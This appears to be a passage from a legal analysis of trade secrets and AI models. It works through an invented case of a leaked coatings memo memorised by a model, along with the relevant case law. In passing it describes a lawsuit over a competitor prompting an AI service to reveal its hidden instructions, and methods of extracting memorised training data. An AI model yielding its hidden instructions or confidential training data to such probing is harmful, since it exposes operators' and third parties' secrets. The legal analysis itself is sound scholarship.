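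*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* raised the question of prompting more directly. OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway, a competitor, in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to get access, then prompted the system to reveal its hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence claimed as a trade secret. The court does not seem to have ruled on whether prompting is an improper means.

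Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might have left open whether an honest user could ask the same questions, because the court could have relied on the borrowed credentials. OpenEvidence also ran the service itself and could choose how to protect its alleged secret, whereas the coatings firm has no control over any service that runs the model.

### When the secret belongs to neither the developer nor the user

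In an ordinary reverse engineering case, the owner of the secret chose to sell the product. Mars earned money from each Cashflow and accepted the risk that a buyer would look inside. The coatings firm did not release the model, earned nothing from it and had no control over what went into it. So the usual reason for letting buyers keep what they find does not apply to the firm, even though someone who queries the model does much what Teknowledge did.

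*Volkswagen* is the nearest precedent. The judge thought the algorithm probably belonged to Thales, which devised it, not Scorpio. Thales was thus in the coatings firm's position, Scorpio in the developer's and the researchers in the rival's. The comparison is imperfect because people have reason to ask where the maker of a program that produces keys for a secret security system got the algorithm. They have less reason to ask where a general-purpose model's answer came from, since the model has learned from billions of pages and hardly any of its answers contain a secret.

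The user's knowledge also matters under the American statutes. Under the Florida act, which is largely identical to the federal one on this point, using a secret is misappropriation if the user knew or had reason to know that it came "from or through" someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. The memo came through the contractor, so a rival that questions the model because it has heard about the leak fits those words well. A chemist who asks an ordinary question does not, because four numbers in an answer are no reason to suspect a breach. The EU Directive similarly covers people who ought to have known that a secret came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

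Whether a user owes a duty of confidence could therefore depend on the form of the model's answer. In *Spycatcher*, Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up may owe a duty of confidence. Mars relied on this passage, but Jacob replied that a customer is meant to receive the machine and sees nothing on it that looks confidential. If the model reproduces the coatings memo with its confidentiality notice, the user is more like the passer-by, although they could reasonably wonder whether the model had made the notice up. A user who receives only a list of settings is more like Mars's customer.

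There is still a serious argument for treating extraction as proper. Secrecy depends on what competitors can learn, and they can find a secret just as easily if it entered the model wrongfully. A widely seen leak can end secrecy for the same reason. METI's general test also supports this conclusion, because it refers to information that people could easily work out from generally available products, not only the owner's. Users also have no practical way to trace an answer to its source, and making them liable for asking a question would be harsh. The Supreme Court's reference to accidental disclosure may also help them, since the contractor was careless but did not steal the secret.

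Someone who gets a secret by accident or mistake can still be liable for using it if they learn in time how they got it, which weakens the accident argument. A broader objection is that if extraction were always proper, a thief could make a stolen secret lawful to use by posting it where crawlers would find it and waiting for the next model. The appeal court in *Bunner* rejected a similar argument about online posting, but that information had already spread widely. Settings that nobody has yet extracted have not spread, so a court could still protect them.

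Much of the conflict disappears if courts separate a user's liability from the question of secrecy. Liability depends on what that user knew or had reason to know, while the settings are readily ascertainable if competitors in general could find them by proper means. The fairest test is probably to imagine a competitor who knows nothing of the leak. If the model gives all four settings in response to ordinary questions about this kind of coating, honest competitors can learn them, and the firm will struggle to keep its secret however the memo got into the model. If only someone who knows about the leaked memo could recover them, that person would be exploiting a known breach of confidence, which a court should not count as a proper means. No court seems to have adopted this test.

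Under the test, if the firm warned the trade that the model had been trained on its memo, competitors could no longer claim to be innocent, but they would also know to look for the memo in the model.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Extraction from downloaded weights looks more like ordinary reverse engineering. Jacob remarked that testing a chip electronically "comes to the same thing" as taking a machine apart. Someone who downloads a model can test it on their own computer as often as they like without deceiving anyone. A licence may restrict what the user does with the weights, but the user makes that promise to the developer, not to the coatings firm.

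A user of a hosted model receives only its answers, and is closer to a visitor to Compulife's website than to the owner of a Cashflow. A determined user is more likely to use deception to get around the provider's limits, so the firm has a better chance of showing that the user used improper means.

In the invented case this advantage matters little, because the rival can download the model and ignore the hosted versions. The settings are readily ascertainable if competitors have even one easy and proper way to get them. If questioning the downloaded model is such a way, it does not matter that every hosted version blocks the answer or has terms that forbid the question. The developer's liability to the firm for releasing the weights depends on what the developer knew and did.

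The firm's best reply is that the model is publicly available but the secret in it is not. *Mars* weighs against this reply, because Jacob gave no weight to how few people could decrypt the data. The Nagoya ruling and *Lange* support the reply. In both, the product was on sale, but the information remained secret because competitors would have had to do a lot of work to get it.

### Whether better tools lower the bar

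Secrets can become easier to work out as tools improve. The alloy in the Osaka case was unprotected because the necessary analysis was generally available and affordable, and an analysis that once needed a specialist can become so too. If an AI system could give any chemist the judgement of an experienced paint manufacturer, a secret like the one in the Nagoya case would be easier to work out than it was in 2021, even if nobody leaked it. Sprankling and IPWatchdog both expect courts to take such tools into account.

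On Easterbrook's reading, what firms in the trade can do matters most. A new extraction method that three research groups understand should matter little until coatings manufacturers can use it or cheaply hire someone who can. Once ordinary software includes the method, the secret's owner can hardly object that competitors would have found the search difficult ten years earlier.

Courts do not always withdraw protection because a new tool makes a secret easier to obtain, though. In *Christopher*, the court held that photographing DuPont's process from the air was improper, even though anyone with a plane and a camera could have done it. The Eleventh Circuit drew on that reasoning in a case about bots, and added that a method may be improper even if the owner took no precautions against it. This helps the coatings firm, which had no way to guard against extraction from somebody else's model.

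The photographers and the bot's operators each sought one company's information. A tool that searches a model for leaked business documents is similar, and a court might well call its use improper. It would be much harder to call it improper to use a general assistant that chemists use every day, so that kind of tool is more likely to expand what counts as readily ascertainable by proper means for everyone.

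AI may also help competitors find the settings without the memo. If a laboratory using such tools could find an equally good combination in two weeks of experiments, that would be independent derivation, which is a proper means of acquiring a secret in every jurisdiction. The firm's secret would be weak even if the model had retained nothing from the memo.

The date of a test also matters, because methods for searching downloaded weights improve while the weights stay the same. Ordinary software might extract all four settings in 2027 from a model that revealed nothing useful in 2025. The later result would matter to a court deciding whether to forbid future use of the settings, but it would not show that they were readily ascertainable when a rival used them in 2025. An expert who tests the model should therefore record which tools coatings manufacturers had at the time of the alleged misappropriation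 and which they have now.

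## What the owner must show

Unlike a patent, a trade secret is not presumed valid, so an owner who sues has to prove that the secret existed. The hypothetical coatings firm would have to define its secret, show that the settings were valuable because competitors lacked them, and show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret before the contractor's leak. A slow response to the leak would make it harder to argue that the settings were still secret when the developer released the model, even though the firm's conduct after the leak is not part of the federal definition.

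### Defining the secret

Owners often lose because they never say exactly what the secret is. Applied Predictive Technologies, which sells business analytics software, accused its competitor MarketDial of taking 14 trade secrets, including deployment guides and customised data feeds. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld a pretrial judgment against the company because, WilmerHale reports, it had given only "cursory, high-level descriptions" of the secrets. The company had called some of them compilations, but a factfinder would still have had no clearly defined secret to evaluate, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined*. WilmerHale also describes a similar case, *Capricorn v. GEICO*, in which the Second Circuit refused to let a software company claim its program "as a whole" as a trade secret.

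The coatings firm can avoid this by stating the four values and explaining why they work together. It should also state how much each value can vary. If it claims any temperature within 20 degrees of 185°C, the claim may cover temperatures the whole trade already uses. But a model that outputs 184°C arguably hasn't revealed the setting if the firm claims exactly 185°C. The firm should set these tolerances before it tests the model, because they determine which outputs count as a match.

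Courts differ on when the owner must define its secrets. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* explains that an owner suing under state law in California's state courts must identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand evidence from the other side. In *Quintara*, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal act, whether the description is particular enough is a question of fact for summary judgment or trial, according to Proskauer's *9th Circuit Clarifies DTSA Trade Secret Disclosure Requirements*. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) says the federal appeals courts disagree about how particular an owner must be. The coatings firm has little to gain from waiting to define its secrets.

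### Who has to prove that the settings were hard to find

Under the federal act, the owner must prove that competitors could not readily have obtained the settings by proper means, which might include questioning the model. This negative may be the hardest thing for the firm to prove. The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026).

Comet makes radio-frequency equipment for chip manufacturing. Three of its engineers left for a competitor, XP Power, with thousands of confidential files, and a jury awarded Comet $40 million. But the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. The Ninth Circuit held in July 2026 that Comet had to prove they were not, and ordered a new trial on the three secrets the jury had found XP misappropriated.

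The court set aside the verdict despite strong evidence of theft. XP's expert had testified that engineers could learn much of the information from public patents and from products already on the market. Comet's lawyers responded mainly by emphasising what XP had taken. The court replied that the test is what "another expert in the field could have learned by proper means", whatever the defendant actually did. Judge Bumatay dissented because he thought a correctly instructed jury would probably have reached the same verdict. In September Comet asked for an extension until 2 November to seek Supreme Court review, according to the docket for *Comet* (2026).

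*Comet* could hurt the coatings firm badly. If other competitors could easily have got the settings from a model, a rival that stole the memo from the contractor could point to that model in its defence under the federal act, even if the rival had never used it.

The same rival would probably fail under California law. The state's legislature removed "readily ascertainable" from its version of the uniform act, but a standard jury instruction brings the phrase back as a defence that the defendant must prove. Daily Journal's *Is Language Stricken from the CUTSA Now an Affirmative Defense* criticises the instruction for excusing defendants who did something wrong. However, an earlier ruling that the Ninth Circuit quoted limits the defence to defendants who actually learned the secret from the source that made it readily ascertainable, and the rival in this example learned it from the memo.

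Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not* notes that the panel's remarks on California were not necessary to its decision, so they do not bind later courts. Even so, if the dispute has enough connection with California, the firm should consider claiming under both laws and keeping both claims until the verdict. The jury instruction in Comet's case became wrong because Comet dropped its California claims during the trial. The difference between the two laws matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it may be if the two sides' experts get different results from the same model.

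### Showing value

Comet also argued that it had proved nobody could readily find its information by proving that the information was valuable. The court disagreed: "Information can be secret without being useful or useful without being secret." The coatings firm therefore needs evidence that the settings are worth money because competitors don't have them. Helpful evidence would include records of failed trials, a lower rate of rejected parts since the firm adopted the settings, or a price that competitors can't match.

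The firm should also separate what it spent on finding the combination from its other research costs. Comet's damages expert used the company's total development costs for each claimed secret, and could not say which costs related to information that competitors could not have found for themselves. This was one reason the court ordered a new trial. If everyone in the trade turned out to know the curing temperature, the firm would need figures that were still valid with the temperature excluded.

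### Arkeyo's unlisted web page

In *Arkeyo, LLC v. Cummins Allison Corporation* (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2017), the owner had put its own secret on a public server. Arkeyo wrote software for coin-counting machines that Cummins made, and the companies had signed a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2016 Arkeyo emailed Cummins that it had posted the software on its website, where it stayed for fifteen months. No visible link led to the page, and search engines did not find it. But the address ended in "new_software", and anyone who typed it in could download everything within minutes.

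Judge Anita Brody found that Arkeyo had taken none of the industry's standard precautions. It had not used a random address, a password or encryption. It had not marked the software as confidential, asked visitors to accept any terms, or scrambled the code to make it harder to reverse engineer. Arkeyo argued that only computers could read most of the files. Brody replied that a free program could turn them back into readable code, which she compared to translating French into English. She considered the non-disclosure agreements "ineffectual" once Arkeyo had made the software available to people who were not bound by them.

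Brody refused Arkeyo a preliminary injunction under Illinois law. At that stage Arkeyo needed only a "significantly better than negligible" chance of winning, and she held that it did not have one. Her ruling did not depend on whether any competitor had found the page.

The coatings firm did not post its own memo, and nine days is much less than fifteen months. But a developer would probably ask which protections on Brody's list the contractor's server had, and which the firm's contract required. The confidentiality agreement may not be enough. Brody cited *Arcor v. Haas*, in which an Illinois court refused to protect customer information even though employees had signed such an agreement, because the company had not restricted access with passwords or tracked paper copies. The crawler's visit could also hurt the firm, because crawlers usually find pages by following links, so the memo may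 have been easier to find than Arkeyo's software.

A developer might also make the weaker argument that extracting the settings is like translating French. The free program recovered the full equivalent of Arkeyo's code, but no program can turn a model's weights back into its training documents.

### Precautions now that memorisation is well known

Owners usually answer *Arkeyo* with *duPont v. Christopher*. The photographers in that case took sixteen aerial pictures of DuPont's plant in Beaumont, Texas, while it was under construction, and refused to name their client, according to CaseBriefsCo's *E.I. Dupont Denemours & Company, Inc. v. Christopher*. The Fifth Circuit did not expect DuPont to build a roof over an unfinished plant. It reasoned that an owner may need ordinary fences but does not have to guard against spying it could not anticipate, detect or prevent. A law review note, *Torts—Trade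 Secrets—Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means*, summarises the ruling as covering cases in which the owner had no reasonable defence. The court was deciding whether the photographers had used improper means, not whether DuPont's precautions were adequate, but both questions depend on what an owner can reasonably do.

Few manufacturers could have anticipated memorisation in 2019, but an owner can hardly call it unforeseeable in 2026, after the Samsung incident and the experiments with books. Although the coatings firm can control where its documents go, it still can't stop a developer from training on a leaked memo or strangers from questioning the model. Courts will therefore probably expect owners to be more careful about sharing documents with AI tools and suppliers, but not to guard against extraction from other people's models.

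A business account helps, but IPWatchdog doubts it would be enough on its own. It expects courts to ask which employees could use the tool, what rules the company had about confidential information, and whether it had trained its staff. It also considers a complete ban on AI counterproductive because employees will find ways round it. The lawyers Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, recommend allowing only approved tools, used through company accounts, with stricter rules for the most valuable secrets. Supplier contracts should forbid training on the company's data and give the company the right to have it deleted. If a supplier fine-tunes a model for the company, the contract should also settle who owns the resulting weights and require the supplier to delete or return them when the work ends. AI agents need access limits too, because several agents together may reach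 more information than any single employee can.

No court has required all of this. As Brody acknowledged in *Arkeyo*, precautions do not have to be perfect, and courts can consider the size and sophistication of the parties. A small manufacturer that keeps process memos out of AI tools and can prove that its staff knew the rule may have a better case than a large one with an elaborate policy that nobody follows. In the invented case, the leak came from a contractor, so rules that applied only to employees would not help much.

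### Relying on a provider's assurances

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Tishler argues that companies that count such assurances among their reasonable measures may be relying on a claim that the book experiments contradict.

A company that let a provider train on its secrets in 2026, relying only on the provider's assurance that models store nothing, would struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable. It would have a better excuse if it had done this in 2023, because a court should judge precautions by what the owner could have known at the time.

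But a business contract need not depend on how models store information. The owner can reply that the provider's duty under the contract is itself a reasonable measure, like a non-disclosure agreement. The book experiments used books that were already in the models' training data, so they don't undermine a promise not to train on a customer's documents. IPWatchdog adds that independent audits of the provider's security help show that the arrangement was reasonable.

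The reply is therefore mostly right, although a contract does not prove that the provider kept its promise. Vinti and Choy warn that a no-training clause can create a false sense of security. The clause does not stop a company's own staff from saving a secret where colleagues can see it, and logs and backups may keep the text for longer than anyone intended. They advise companies to check before signing how a provider actually retains and deletes data. An owner with the contract, the account settings and a record of that check has much better evidence than one with only a provider's general statement about how models work.

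### Responding to a leak

In *Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet Through Sequential Preservation* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Rowe proposed a test for secrets posted online. A court would first decide whether the information was a trade secret before the posting, looking mainly at the owner's precautions. It would then consider how long the information was online, how quickly the owner acted, and how far the information spread. If the secret had survived, the court would go on to ask whether the recipient knew, or should have known, that it was a trade secret.

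Rowe expects owners to monitor the internet and to act within 24 to 48 hours of discovering a leak, because she thinks information that stays online for longer is much more likely to become generally known. The Scientology documents in *Lerma* fail her test after ten days online, and the DVD association in *Bunner* sued too late, after about two months. She intends leaked secrets to keep their protection only in exceptional cases, and makes no allowance for an owner whose agent caused the leak. Her test is an academic proposal, but the coatings firm can use it to anticipate what a sceptical judge might ask.

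Nine days is well over Rowe's guideline, though she accepts that the right limit depends on the circumstances. The length of exposure is less informative when the exposure is through a model, because downloaded copies of the weights cannot be recalled. A court could look instead at how quickly the firm acted once it knew, or should have known, about the leak. The firm should have the file removed, ask the crawler's operator to delete its copy, and write to developers likely to use the collection. A letter that arrives before training could keep the memo out of the model. After a known leak, the firm could also test major new open-weight models on its own computers. It would be unreasonable to expect an owner with no sign of a leak to test every new model for every confidential document.

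Nevada has had a statute on online leaks since 2001. Under it, a leaked secret stays protected if the owner, within a reasonable time, gets an injunction to have it removed. Rowe considers the law poorly grounded. Such an injunction also would not remove a secret from model weights that people have already downloaded.

Rowe measures the extent of disclosure by looking at a website's audience and how much of the secret appeared there. A court should ask how often people without the memo can get the settings from a model, and how many of the four they get.

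The recipient's knowledge depends partly on warnings. Rowe gives weight to confidentiality markings and to notice from the owner, and she thinks notice may count even after the first disclosure. A model's answer may omit the memo's markings, but the firm can still notify the developer, who cannot claim ignorance after that date. The firm should send the letter privately and identify the file by its address, date and hash, without quoting the settings.

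### Recording an extraction test

The firm needs its tests to support two arguments, that the developer trained on the memo and that the settings are not readily ascertainable. The model supports the first if it completes the memo from its true opening, and the second if it fails to give the settings to a chemist who has never seen the memo and asks ordinary questions. The same model can do both. The firm should run and report both tests, because the developer's expert will probably run whichever one it leaves out.

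The coatings firm should preserve the evidence before it tests anything. Arkeyo took down its web page without making a forensic copy, and Cummins accused it of destroying evidence. Brody rejected the accusation because Arkeyo's president had not acted in bad faith and knew that Cummins already had the file. The coatings firm should get the contractor to copy the memo, the server's settings and its logs before deleting the file. It should also keep a dated copy of the model's weights, since the developer may later replace the version it offers.

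An independent expert, bound by a confidentiality order, should run the known-opening test on a computer with no network connection. A second tester, a coatings chemist who does not know the settings, should ask the ordinary questions, because someone who knows the temperature is 185°C may unintentionally steer the model towards it. Both testers should fix the number of attempts in advance and record the model version, every input, the rule for choosing tokens and every output, including failures.

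Failed attempts to extract the secret can be useful evidence for the owner. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the chance of getting all four settings in one attempt is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. After $n$ failures, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. This limit applies only to the kinds of question the chemist asked, so an opponent can still argue that a better question would have worked.

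The expert also needs control texts that were never in the training data, such as memos that never left the firm's system. If the model completes those just as well, its success with the leaked memo may come from wording the memos share. As a second control, the expert should test versions of the leaked memo with different but plausible settings. The expert should also compare the results with those from a model released before the leak.

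The firm should file the full report under seal, since Judge Brinkema counted an open court file against the owner in *Lerma*. A public version can call the settings A, B, C and D, give the numbers of successes and attempts, and leave out any input that worked.

If the firm also wants to search the developer's records, it should ask for a narrow search. In *UEC Holdings v. Hatcher*, decided in September 2026, the Sixth Circuit threw out an order for a forensic examination of all the defendants' "relevant data sources". According to WilmerHale, the order did not limit which devices and information the examiner could search, and did not protect the defendants' own secrets. The coatings firm could ask a neutral examiner to search one crawl collection for the memo's address and a few distinctive passages, and to report only the matches.

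The table sets out the invented firm's case, with the weakness an opponent is most likely to attack.

| What to prove | Evidence | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A defined secret | Sealed statement of the four settings and their tolerances; the memo itself | The memo lists the settings without explaining that they work together |
| Value from secrecy | Trial records, reject rates and the cost of finding the combination | The accounts mix these costs with other research |
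| Not generally known | Complete server logs; a search of trade literature | The logs have gaps, or the crawl collection was public |
| Not readily ascertainable | The chemist's failed questions; the cost of finding the settings by experiment | A better question or a newer tool succeeds |
| Reasonable measures | The contractor's agreement, storage rules and access list | The firm never checked how the contractor stored files |
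| Prompt response | Dated removal requests and letters to the crawler's operator and the developer | Nobody noticed the leak for nine days |
| The model learned the settings from the memo | A match in the training data, or a long verbatim passage with controls | The passage is standard wording that appears elsewhere |

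## What the developer must show

If the hypothetical coatings firm sues, the developer could argue that the four settings are readily ascertainable, and so not a secret, because its model outputs them to anyone who asks. That could defeat the claim under the federal act, but the developer would also be admitting that it released a model that discloses a confidential memo.

How much the admission weakens the developer's case depends on whether the settings were still secret when it released the weights. Under the reasoning in *Bunner*, someone who posts information that is already public has not disclosed a secret. If the nine days on the contractor's server ended the secrecy, the developer released nothing secret and does not need to argue about its model. If the settings were still secret, its argument implies that the release made them available. That sounds like disclosure, so the developer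 would need another defence, most likely that it did not know the memo was there.

American federal procedure allows inconsistent defences, so the developer may argue both that the model retained nothing and that the settings are easy to get from it, although one expert could hardly support both. The developer might also face an unsympathetic jury. Hrdy reports in Written Description that her research with two colleagues strongly suggests judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when a defendant used AI to get the secret.

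The firm must similarly reconcile its claim that the developer disclosed the settings with its claim that competitors cannot readily find them. Both can be true if extracting the settings is possible but takes considerable skill and expense. Otherwise, the firm can argue that the release destroyed a secret that had existed until then, and ask for compensation.

### What the developer has to know

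The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) lists acquisition, disclosure and use as forms of misappropriation. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows or has reason to know that someone acquired it by improper means. Disclosing or using it without the owner's consent is wrongful in any of these situations:

- The person used improper means to learn the secret.
- At the time of the disclosure or use, the person knew or had reason to know that the secret came "from or through" someone who had used improper means or owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Learning it in circumstances that create such a duty also counts.
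- Before materially changing position, the person knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and had reached them by accident or mistake.

The hypothetical memo came through the contractor, which fits the words "from or through", but the firm has no evidence that anyone at the developer had reason to know how it came.

Article 4 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive prohibits unauthorised copying of files under the owner's lawful control, without expressly requiring knowledge. The owner could bring this claim against a crawler's operator, who would reply that putting pages on a public server invites visitors to read them. But anyone who gets a secret second-hand is liable only if they knew or ought to have known of the breach.

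The Directive also covers the sale of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. The seller must again have known or had reason to know. One memo among billions of documents is unlikely to benefit a general-purpose model significantly, and a court might not regard a file of weights as goods.

### xAI v. OpenAI

Knowledge is hard to plead even when the defendant has hired the plaintiff's former employees. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after a series of staff departures in 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other secrets. It did not allege that a model had memorised anything. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 but let xAI try again, then dismissed it for good on 15 June.

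The second complaint centred on Xuechen Li, an xAI engineer who gave OpenAI a presentation about his work while it was recruiting him. The first page of his slides said "confidential material". In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), Lin explained that this label did not show that OpenAI knew it was hearing a trade secret, because xAI had pleaded nothing to rule out innocent explanations. Li might never have displayed the page or read it out. The interviewers might have thought the label referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential, or realised that the material was xAI's but considered it sensitive rather than a trade secret.

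Lin contrasted the case with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the defendant allegedly received a report bearing Genentech's name and the words "Confidential" and "Internal Only", and was told not to show it to others. The hypothetical memo would help the coatings firm more if it carried similar markings. But Genentech's report went to people, who could read the cover page, whereas a crawler copied the memo.

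Lin's second reason could matter more to AI developers. She held that acquiring a secret under the federal act requires active conduct, so merely receiving one is not enough. She quoted *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California court wrote that "acquire" implies "conduct directed to that objective". xAI cited a Ninth Circuit case that used a dictionary definition of acquisition, "to come into possession, control, or power of disposal", but Lin thought the definition did not settle whether passive receipt counts.

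She also refused to let xAI wait for evidence from other litigation, because xAI should have investigated before suing. This is a problem for the owner of a leaked document, since the best evidence of what a developer knew is usually in the developer's own files. The ruling may be overturned. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

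### Crawling, training, release and answers

A developer that runs a crawler is more active than an interviewer who listens to a presentation. But because it directs the crawler at the web in general, it could argue under *Silvaco* that it never set out to get the memo. Lack of knowledge is probably a better defence, since nobody reads most of what a crawler copies. That defence would fail if the crawler had got past a login with someone else's password, because the developer's own means might then be improper. A developer that downloads somebody else's crawl collection is one step further from the contractor's breach.

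The federal act does not define "use", but training is most naturally a use of the text. METI takes that view of AI development in its guidelines on shared data. The developer could argue that it used the memo only as a sample of technical English and never cured a coating. That argument is fair if the model learned only sentence patterns from the memo, but much less convincing if the model now gives customers the firm's settings.

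Proving use is difficult in ordinary AI cases. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that even leading AI companies cannot fully explain how their models produce an answer, so a plaintiff can hardly trace a particular ability of a model to a particular stolen file. It recommends looking for outward signs of copying. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a new company demonstrated advanced self-driving ten weeks after WeRide's former hardware chief left WeRide. WeRide's expert thought independent development in that time was impossible, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the defendant's software allegedly had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

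Memorisation can make proof easier than it was for xAI, whose source code and training methods would not normally appear in a chatbot's answers. If the model reproduced the memo's settings and a typing error the contractor had made, the firm would have evidence similar to the bugs in Autodesk's case.

Releasing the weights is the act most likely to count as disclosure, if people can recover the settings from them. The developer can disclose the memo without having read it. But it must have had reason to know of the breach when it released the weights, and a developer that had heard nothing from the firm probably had no such reason.

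A provider that hosts a model discloses the four settings to a user when the model includes them in an answer, and what matters is what the provider knew at the time of each answer. When a stranger runs a downloaded model, the answer is generated on the stranger's computer and the developer may never know about it. The firm would then have to base its claim on the developer's release of the model.

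### What changes after notice

A letter from the firm can give the developer reason to know about the leak from then on, but it cannot make the developer's earlier conduct knowing. The Directive's preamble expressly recognises that someone who acquired a secret in good faith may learn of a leak through a notice from the secret's owner.

The developer may first argue that it had already changed its position by spending millions of dollars on training. The federal act mentions a change of position only for secrets received by accident or mistake. It has no such exception when a person knows that the secret came through someone who breached a duty. The contractor's leak was both careless and a breach of duty, so the firm should rely on the breach. A court might still be reluctant to penalise a developer for investments made innocently, but it could take those into account when choosing a remedy.

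| What the developer does after the letter | The firm's position | The developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the crawled file in an archive | Weak, because possession alone is not misappropriation | It kept the file as evidence |
| Trains a new model on the file | Strong on knowledge | It used the words and not the process |
| Goes on answering questions on a hosted service | Strong if the answers include the settings | Nobody has received them |
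| Leaves the weights up for download | Fairly strong, because each download may be a new disclosure | It made one disclosure, before the letter |
| Does nothing about copies that strangers already have | Weak, because the developer does not control them | It cannot recall them |

The firm's letter should identify the file and explain the contractor's duty and the breach. After *xAI*, a developer could plausibly say that a general complaint about "confidential information" gave it no reason to know which text was secret or why. A developer that then searches its data and finds no copy has a good answer.

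Most courts would probably expect a developer that receives a letter claiming that its model learned a trade secret to at least check the web address against a crawl index, which takes little effort. But it would be unreasonable to treat every unverified letter as proof of knowledge, because large developers probably receive some from people who are mistaken about what a model learned.

### Whether the weights contain the text

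Even if the developer knew about the memo when it released the weights, it could argue that it disclosed nothing, because weights are only numbers that represent statistical patterns. Copyright lawyers have debated this argument far more than trade secret lawyers have.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They conclude that such a model is a "copy" of the memorised data in the copyright sense. On their account, memorisation happens during training and a later output only reveals it, so a user who asks a clever question doesn't put the text into the model.

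The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes the *New York Times*'s copyright if you measure it in the right units and translate the result into English. The serious point is that a sufficiently detailed prompt can supply the text that the model then appears to remember. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing partly in response to Cowen, argue that a model is much better at producing some texts than others, whereas a toothpick can yield any article equally well if you already know what it says. An expert can therefore measure whether a model favours the true settings in the coatings memo over equally plausible ones, as it would if it had memorised the memo.

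The argument is convincing for text that a model readily reproduces, but less clearly so for a passage that takes a hundred thousand attempts to extract. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) write that American courts applying current law will most likely find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases but had no clients as of July 2026.

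### GEMA and Getty

Two European rulings in November 2025 seem to conflict. On 4 November, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Regional Court of Munich I held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine German authors' song lyrics.

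GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, showed that ChatGPT reproduced much of the disputed song lyrics in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court concluded that the models' parameters embodied the lyrics, which was enough to count as reproduction under German law.

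Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence concerned what ChatGPT could output, and that the court only inferred what its parameters contained. That is true, but researchers infer memorisation in the same way. Long verbatim passages are good evidence for that inference, much better than four numbers would be.

Getty dropped its claim about copying during training and argued instead that importing the finished model, Stable Diffusion, into Britain was unlawful. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright, and did not claim that the model stored any of its works. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that Justice Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible but held that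 an infringing copy must actually contain a reproduction. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in the evidence. The Munich court saw outputs that matched the lyrics, while the claimant in London did not allege that the model stored its training data. Neither decision establishes that all models contain their training data or that none do. If the coatings firm could show that the model reproduces its memo, its evidence would resemble GEMA's.

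Neither ruling is final. Förster (2026) lists an appeal in the Munich case as pending. Smith let Getty appeal on the infringing-copy point, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports on Getty's challenge in the Court of Appeal.

The EU's highest court may not settle the issue soon, either. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court declined to refer its own questions there and pointed to a pending Hungarian case. But in November 2026 the adviser in that case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the EU court not answer the questions about training, partly for lack of evidence that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General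 ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) still concludes that training involves acts of reproduction, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical points are provisional.

### Why a copyright ruling does not settle secrecy

Copyright protects the way someone expresses information, while trade secret law protects the information itself. If a copy of the memo is sealed in an envelope, the settings are still secret. A model that outputs all four settings in different wording reveals everything the firm wanted to protect, even though it may contain no copy of the memo's prose.

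| What the model does | Is there a copy for copyright purposes? | What happens to the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the memo, but only from its true opening | Probably, on Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition | It may well survive |
| Gives all four settings in new words to anyone who asks | Probably not | It is at serious risk |
| Repeats only the memo's safety warnings | Possibly, if they are original and substantial | Nothing, because the settings stay hidden |

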